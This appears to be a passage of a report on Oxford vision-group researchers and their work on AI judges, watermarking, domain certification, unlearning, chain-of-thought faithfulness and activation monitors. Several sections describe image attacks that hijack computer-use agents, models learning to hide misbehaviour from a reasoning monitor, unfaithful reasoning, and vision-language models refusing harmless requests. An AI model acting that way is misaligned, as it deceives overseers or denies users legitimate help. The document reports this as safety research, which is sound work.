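observed agreement = average over questions of the sum of p1(option) × p2(option)

This is how often the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has n options, then

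chance agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) / (n − 1)

The formula divides by n − 1 because two independent models that are both wrong will usually choose different wrong options. With ten options and averages of 0.9, chance agreement is about 81.1%. A CAPA score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a positive score means they share more mistakes than independent models would.

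To test whether judges favour models like themselves, the team gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions across 14 subjects, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. The multiple-choice answers provided the CAPA scores and each model's true accuracy. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% against 41%. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was 0.84.

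Some of that correlation could be harmless, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, averaging about 0.53, but remained statistically significant for every judge. The correlations were weaker for larger Qwen and Llama judges. Leaving a judge's own answers out of a ranking, as some leaderboards do, is therefore not enough to remove its bias.

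The team also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that copies and close relatives would not inflate the result. Average similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. If this trend continues, even a more capable AI overseer will tend to miss the errors that people most need it to catch.

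Differences between models also helped in training. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from the answers of a smaller one that has already specialized in the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the smaller models. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models had been less alike (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). This suggests that the larger model combines the smaller one's knowledge with its own.

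These results are all correlations. To show that similarity itself causes the bias, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The similarity scores also come from multiple-choice questions, whereas people mostly use language models for free text. The nine judges date from 2024, so the size of the bias may differ in current models.

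Prabhu has since moved towards other subjects. According to his homepage in April 2026, he was still a postdoc in Tübingen and was looking for a job. He listed his interests as agents that monitor their own reasoning and learn from their mistakes, training that lets models improve themselves, long-horizon reasoning, benchmarking, and forecasting scientific discoveries. Most of these aim to make models more capable. Benchmarking is the closest to the CAPA paper, since he wants to find questions on which one model fails and its competitors succeed.

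Jishnu Mukhoti, who had worked on the focal loss, left safety-related research. In his last project at Oxford, he found that fine-tuning could make a large model forget much of what it had learned about concepts outside the new task. He became AI lead at Finster AI, a financial software company, in January 2024, six months before he finished his DPhil, according to his online CV as of May 2025.

### Aleksandar Petrov and watermarks

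Petrov had joined Google DeepMind by October 2025, when *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) listed him as a contributor there. Rudy Bunel, who had worked on network verification at Oxford, was a core contributor and was also at Google DeepMind. Petrov listed only Oxford as his affiliation on a watermarking paper with Meta researchers, but researchers often list the institution where they did the work.

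SynthID is Google's system for watermarking AI-generated content with a hidden signal that software can detect. Developers can also record an image's origin in its metadata, but anyone can strip that out, and websites often do so by accident. SynthID puts the signal in the image itself. After a generator produces an image, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels slightly, and a second network, the decoder, can later find the mark. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any generator. By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, people can now upload an image to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and ask whether Google's AI created or altered it.

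The mark has to survive compression, cropping and deliberate attacks. To erase or forge it, an attacker needs a small change to the pixels that flips the decoder's output, the same problem Petrov and Bunel had studied in image classifiers. Gowal and colleagues aimed for less than certification. They considered perfect security impossible and tried to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

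Petrov's first paper on watermarks, from January 2025, came from Adobe Research and Oxford. He and his co-authors examined whether one image can carry several watermarks. A photographer, a publisher and an AI developer might each want to add one, using different software. A browser would then have to try every decoder, unless the image also carried a standard watermark that identified the right one. Petrov and his co-authors expected each new watermark to destroy the previous one, which would rule out both uses.

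In *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied every pairing of eight watermarking methods, in both orders, to 1,020 stock images. They counted a message as recovered only if every bit was correct. The table shows the percentage of messages recovered for some pairs.

| First watermark | Second watermark | First alone | First, with second added | Second alone | Second, on top of first |
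|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark B | SSL | 96 | 94 | 94 | 98 |
| SSL | TrustMark B | 94 | 82 | 96 | 95 |
| RivaGAN | TrustMark B | 76 | 71 | 96 | 96 |
| SSL | HiDDeN | 94 | 36 | 15 | 16 |
| DwtDctSvd | RoSteALS | 85 | 5 | 72 | 72 |
| TrustMark B | TrustMark Q | 96 | 0 | 94 | 94 |

In most pairs, the first message survived well. Order can matter, as SSL and TrustMark B do better together when TrustMark B is applied first. RoSteALS did the most damage to earlier watermarks. Applying the same method twice always destroyed the first message, and so did combining the two versions of TrustMark. Even the 36% in the fourth row is far above chance, since a random guess at a 30-bit message is right about one time in a billion.

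However, adding a second watermark always lowered image quality. When the team weakened the combined watermarks until image quality was about the average of the two methods used alone, recovery rates dropped considerably, though most pairs still kept some of both messages. Petrov and his co-authors suggested that different methods happen to hide information in largely separate directions of the space of possible images, but they could not explain why.

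Coexistence also allows two methods to be combined. TrustMark B and a longer version of SSL each carry 100 bits, so together they carry 200, with some loss of accuracy and robustness. The user can devote part of the extra space to an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the decoder can repair mistakes, but giving up 100 of the 200 bits guarantees the repair of only 15 errors. Even so, in one test, RoSteALS and SSL together carried the same 100 bits as RoSteALS alone, with almost 15% higher accuracy and better image quality. In another, a single strong method with its own error correction beat the combination at every level of quality.

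The team tested only methods with open-source code, so the results do not show whether SynthID can share an image with other watermarks. Later research suggests that coexistence depends on the system. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes watermarks that developers build into the image generator. When the researchers added other watermarks on top, the share of correctly read bits fell by less than one percentage point for one generator and by seven to eight points for another. In *Signpost Watermarking* (2026), Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse, two of whom had worked on the 2025 paper with Petrov, found the same coexistence in video. They also trained watermarks specifically to coexist.

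Images may be able to hold much more hidden information than current methods put in them. In *We Can Hide More Bits* (the paper with Meta), Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues calculated how many distinct messages an image can hold if the changes must stay small and survive a given edit. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels that must survive a 30-degree rotation, their conservative estimate was 14,676 bits. Leading methods hide only 100 to 200 bits, although their messages must survive many kinds of edit. To show that higher capacities are possible in practice, the team trained a larger version of an existing model. It hid 1,024 bits, four times as many as the original, with similar quality and robustness.

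### Jindong Gu, at Google and Oxford

Gu received his doctorate from the University of Munich in 2022 and joined the Torr Vision Group as a postdoc in 2023. Two later biographies list him at both Google and Oxford and differ mainly in which post they put first. UCSP's *Jindong Gu*, a speaker biography that a Peruvian university had online in 2025, introduces him as a senior research scientist at Google who is also a senior research fellow at Oxford. It places him first on the Gemini safety team at DeepMind and then on a Google team called CAIR, where he works on making AI agents reliable. The University of Oxford's *Jindong Gu* page, as it stood in June 2026, lists him as a senior researcher and member of the group who works part-time at Google.

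His publications also span both. In April 2025, he co-authored the paper on ShieldGemma 2, an image-moderation model. Its text-only predecessor was one of the judges that Eiras tested. Torr co-authored most of his papers from that autumn.

Gu also explains why he works on safety in *Jindong Gu*, a profile from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He says that responsible development is crucial to safeguarding humanity's future. His example from his own research is making text-to-image generators behave responsibly, which is closer to the older kind of safety work that Petrov described in his thesis.

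Much of Gu's research is on vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Attackers can also use images to target these models, since a carefully altered picture can get a model to ignore its safety training. The models also tend to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. This is a particular problem in medicine and education, where people have good reasons to ask about sensitive subjects.

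In *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025), Xia, Chen and colleagues, including Gu and Torr, turned the attacker's technique into a defence. They collected examples of harmful and harmless requests and calculated how changing each pixel of an image would affect the model's responses. They then adjusted the pixels to make the model refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. The resulting picture, which they called a Magic Image, works as a visual prompt, so the model's weights stay the same. They reported a better balance between safety and helpfulness, including on data they had not used to make the image, with no loss of general performance.

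Most vision-language models take in an image as a series of vectors alongside the text, so a Magic Image resembles the learned prefixes that Petrov studied. Like those prefixes, it may work by selecting between things the model can already do, in this case refusing and answering.

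## Researchers who stayed at Oxford, 2024 to 2026

### Adel Bibi and domain certification

Adel Bibi completed his PhD in 2020 at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. KAUST's *Adel Bibi* page lists Bernard Ghanem as his supervisor. Like the group he later joined, he started in computer vision, and the earliest papers in ML Anthology's *Bibi, Adel* list are about tracking objects in video. He came to Oxford as a postdoc with Torr in October 2020 and was a senior researcher by April 2024, when MBZUAI's *AI Safety Research* (2024) announced his talk at the Abu Dhabi university.

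Bibi's earlier guarantees for image classifiers covered only small changes to a picture. But someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, so a useful guarantee for a chatbot has to hold for every possible prompt.

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) offered such a guarantee for chatbots that cover a single subject. Bibi and Torr were co-authors and were also among the DPhil supervisors of the first author, Cornelius Emde, who defended his thesis in November 2025, according to his website. Alasdair Paren was a postdoc at Oxford.

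Their example is a health service whose chatbot should not help with tax fraud, however cleverly a user asks. The system uses two language models. A capable general model writes a candidate answer. A much smaller "guide" model, which has learned only from text on the permitted subject, then gives that answer a probability. The guide never receives the prompt, so an attacker can influence it only through the answer itself. The system accepts the answer if

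log₂(L / G) ≤ k × N

where L is the probability that the general model gave the answer in response to the prompt, G is the guide's probability for the same answer, N is the answer's length in tokens, and k is a strictness setting that the operator chooses. If the answer fails, the general model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to reply.

The rule lets an answer through only when L is at most 2^(kN) × G, and the general model has at most T chances to produce it. So for any prompt at all,

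chance that the system gives this answer ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, k is 2 and the system makes one attempt. The answer passes if the general model's probability per token is, on average, at most 2² = 4 times the guide's. If an on-topic answer has a probability of 0.1 per token under the general model and 0.05 under the guide, the ratio is 2 and it passes. If an off-topic answer has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, the ratio is 10 and it fails. An attacker's prompt that makes the general model more likely to write the off-topic answer only raises the ratio. That answer passes only if the general model's probability is at most 0.04 per token, so no prompt can raise its chance of appearing above 0.04¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

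For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the general model and a guide about a fortieth of its size. Their off-topic material was answers to questions on other subjects, such as geography. When they set the bound at 1 in 100,000 for every off-topic answer in the test set, the system wrongly rejected 15% of the medical answers. They also ran a medical benchmark, marking a question correct only if the general model got it right and the system accepted the correct written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without the guarantee to 66.7% with a bound of 1 in 100,000, and to 47.7% with a bound of 1 in 10 billion.

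The bound applies to each answer separately. Adding up the bounds for all off-topic answers would limit the chance of going off topic at all, but there are far too many to list, so Emde and colleagues certified the system against a finite test set instead. They suggested that a service handling ten requests a second, whose operator could tolerate one off-topic response a year, would need a bound of about 1 in a billion. Even if every off-topic answer met that bound, such answers could together appear more than once a year.

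Ignoring the prompt also has a drawback. A guide trained on tax advice gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about filing taxes or showering, though it is a good answer only to the first. Small guides also represent meaning poorly and may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite. The method can therefore keep a medical chatbot on the subject of medicine without making its advice correct.

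### Images that misdirect agents

Bibi leads a project with Torr and Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute on evaluating and certifying the safety of AI agents that operate a computer. These agents can send emails, move money and change files, as well as write text. The project received one of 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 from the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*.

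Many such agents use a vision-language model to interpret screenshots before deciding what to do. An ordinary-looking picture on a website, in an advertisement or in a social media post could therefore carry instructions that only the model picks up. In *MIP Against Agent*, a 2025 conference paper listed in ML Anthology, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, including Bibi and Torr, reported that malicious images can hijack these agents. A user might see nothing wrong, because the agent would come across the picture during a normal task.

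The risk is more serious if an image that misdirects one model also misdirects others. Paren said that attacks transfer poorly, which makes them "largely infeasible against closed frontier systems for now". He does not know whether this reflects the limits of current attacks or something more fundamental. If better attacks did transfer, one image on a popular website could affect agents from several companies.

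The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is paying for research on this question until June 2027, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*, which was online in June 2026. Bibi and Torr lead the project. Paren is also involved, although the university describes him as a former postdoc and the group lists him as a former member. Much of the money will buy access to leading commercial models so the team can test them on a large scale. Bibi said they were also studying inaudible sounds that might trigger a voice assistant.

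Two more grants appear in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity*, also online in June 2026, when Bibi was still a senior researcher. One is a 36-month grant from KAUST that will support a postdoc and Bibi's work with Ghanem, his former supervisor, on making AI agents safe and reliable. The other gives Oxford €582,000 from Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, for its part in a three-year project called GENESIS-AI. The project's 18 partners include Siemens, Airbus and Bosch, where Puneet Dokania also works. Bibi leads Oxford's part and will recruit postdocs with Dokania and Torr. GENESIS-AI is mainly about using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and only partly about the safety of AI itself.

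In December 2026, the Torr Vision Group listed Christian Schroeder de Witt both as a graduated PhD student and as an associate member, with the title of collaborating principal investigator. *Illusory Attacks* (2024), which he co-wrote with Bibi and Torr, studies attacks against decision-making systems and how easily the victim can detect them. The three also worked with Dokania on a 2025 paper about language models whose internal workings are easier to interpret.

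### Fazl Barez and the limits of unlearning

Fazl Barez was a PhD researcher when he contributed to the House of Lords response in September 2023. A version of his website with news up to December 2023 described him as a research fellow in the Torr Vision Group, where he led the safety research. He was also a policy fellow at RAND, an American research organization, and co-director of Apart Research, an AI safety group. By October 2025, he was a senior postdoctoral research fellow at a centre for AI policy research, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Fazl Barez* page. The page also lists past work as a research consultant for Anthropic.

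In 2026, Barez was leading the Technical Safety & Governance Lab, which is in the same department as the Torr Vision Group. The lab names him and Robert Trager as its principal investigators. It had two research fellows, four graduate students and three research assistants. Barez also teaches Oxford's courses on AI safety and alignment and on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, according to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez* page.

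One of the lab's interests is removing dangerous abilities from models. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, January 2025) set out the difficulties, arguing that machine unlearning works better for deleting data than for controlling what a model can do. Barez led the project and wrote most of the paper. Ameya Prabhu contributed substantially to two sections, and the other co-authors included Bibi, Torr, Trager and Amartya Sanyal, another of the group's former students.

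Unlearning began largely as a response to privacy law. If someone asks a company to delete their records, the company knows which records to remove and can test whether the model still reproduces them. A dangerous ability doesn't correspond to a specific set of records. It may come from combining pieces of knowledge that are harmless on their own. For example, a model could derive a way to break into a computer system from ordinary programming knowledge. Removing all those pieces would ruin the model for legitimate users.

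The same knowledge can also help with defence. Security professionals need detailed information about software flaws, and a model that has lost it may miss flaws in code it is writing. Whether the information is dangerous depends on who is asking and why, but deleting it from the model takes it away from everyone.

A model may retain knowledge even when unlearning appears to succeed. One unlearning method trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, which often damages unrelated skills. Another pushes the model's internal representation of a dangerous subject towards random noise. Barez and colleagues cited an analysis suggesting that much of this method's effect comes from adding noise when the subject comes up, rather than from removing knowledge. They also cited several studies in which a little fine-tuning restored the knowledge, in some cases with harmless data on unrelated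 subjects. Jain and colleagues had reached a similar view of safety training, which seemed to work as a filter.

This makes it hard to measure whether unlearning has worked. A model may fail every question about a subject but regain the ability to answer after fine-tuning, or when a user approaches the subject indirectly. Barez and colleagues therefore wanted tests in which people try to recover the knowledge. Repeated unlearning is also a problem because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded.

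The paper is a review with no experiments of its own. The evidence on relearning is strong, but the claim that models can rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge rests mainly on reasoning and hypothetical examples, and the paper gives no estimate of how often this happens. It concludes that unlearning can be one part of a safety system and that controlling abilities will also need other methods.

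### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering, which often improves the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) warned against treating this reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer. Paren, Bibi and Trager were among the co-authors, as was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

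They called a chain of thought faithful if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include every factor that influenced the answer. In one experiment they cited, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the position in their written reasoning and instead gave reasons for whatever answer they had chosen.

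Newer models trained specifically to reason did better, but not well. When researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The figures depend on the test, and another study put DeepSeek-R1 at 59%, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same reasoning training.

Models also make mistakes in their written reasoning that don't affect the result. A model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The correct value must have come from computation that the text doesn't show. Barez and colleagues suggested that this happens partly because a transformer processes information along many paths at once, while a written explanation has to go one step at a time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example,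 it combined a rough estimate with other calculations in parallel, but it described the standard method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues acknowledged that much of this evidence comes from small models.

To find out how many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation, they collected 1,000 recent preprints whose abstracts mentioned the technique. GPT-4o read the four most relevant passages of each and judged that 24.4% presented written reasoning as a way to make their own system or dataset interpretable, 3.4% described it as interpretable without relying on it in this way, and 72.2% did neither. The first group made up a larger share of the papers on medicine (16 of 42) and self-driving vehicles (17 of 27). Only four papers were on law, and one of them was in this group.

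The survey's estimate is rough. The team classified 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83. They also began their instructions to GPT-4o by asserting that a chain of thought is not interpretable, which may have influenced its decisions. And a paper can call its system interpretable just because users can follow the output, which is a weaker claim than the one Barez and colleagues were disputing.

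The main reply is that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. A monitor needs signs of cheating or harmful planning to appear in the text often enough, not a full account of every cause. Barez and colleagues included a version of this argument among the opposing views in their paper. On hard problems, a model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer, in which case the text is part of the computation. The paper cites work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which AI agents' written reasoning revealed that the agents were exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

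Korbak and colleagues agreed in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that prompting a model to think out loud puts more of the relevant computation into words, but cautioned that when a model has no special reasoning training, its written reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, called the ability to monitor reasoning a significant but fragile opportunity and recommended that developers measure it when deciding whether to deploy a model.

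Baker and colleagues also showed why this monitoring is fragile. When they used the monitor's verdicts in training, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. The two positions are therefore partly compatible. Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to investigate a model, but its absence is weak evidence that the model is safe, especially if the developer has trained the model to satisfy the monitor.

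### Monitoring a model from the inside

A monitor can also read a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of its text. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), Oldfield, Torr and colleagues developed such a monitor to detect harmful requests. Bibi and Barez were the senior authors, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each of a prompt's average activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful. This takes very little computation, but each neuron's weight is fixed regardless of the other neurons' activations. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, Oldfield and colleagues found a neuron that counted as evidence of harm in combination with a second neuron and of harmlessness in combination with a third.

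Their monitor starts with the linear probe and adds terms for pairs of neurons, then triples, and so on up to groups of five:

score = linear probe + pairs + triples + fours + fives

A term for every possible group would need an enormous number of weights, so they used a compressed form. The term for groups of size k is

λ₁(u₁·z)^k + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)^k

where the λs and us are learned. They trained the terms one at a time, keeping the earlier ones fixed, so the monitor gives a usable answer wherever it stops.

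An operator can set a fixed number of terms for every prompt, or have the monitor add terms only until its estimate passes a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, it stops once the probability of harm is below 10% or above 90%. If the linear probe gives 98%, the monitor flags the prompt immediately. If it gives 60%, the monitor adds the pairs and checks again. Each extra term has about 64 times as many weights as the linear probe, so stopping early avoids most of the computation. On Gemma, this mode often matched the full monitor's accuracy while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe alone.

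Oldfield and colleagues trained the monitor on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 prompts that includes many disguised harmful requests. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on the collection's test set for the linear probe, the full monitor, and a small neural network with about as many weights as the full monitor. An F1 score falls both when a monitor misses harmful prompts and when it flags harmless ones.

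| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The gains over the linear probe are small, from 0.04 to 1.35 points. On Llama, a simpler probe that uses only pairs scored 84.78, slightly better than the full monitor. Accuracy also sometimes fell as the monitor used more terms.

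The difference was larger on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the linear probe for Gemma wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts. The full monitor wrongly flagged 8.0% and caught slightly more of the toxic prompts. But more than half of the prompts the full monitor flagged were harmless according to ToxicChat's labels. Oldfield and colleagues attributed this mainly to the two datasets' different definitions of harm, a problem similar to the one Alloula and colleagues found with LLM judges.

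Because the score is a sum, users of the monitor can see exactly how much each pair of neurons contributed to a decision, which they cannot learn from a chain of thought. But this breakdown is hard to use. When the request was for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the score after adding the pairs was 18.11, and the pairs that contributed most towards "harmful" added about 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledged that pairs of neurons have no obvious meaning to a human reader, and suggested applying the method to features that are easier to interpret than single neurons.
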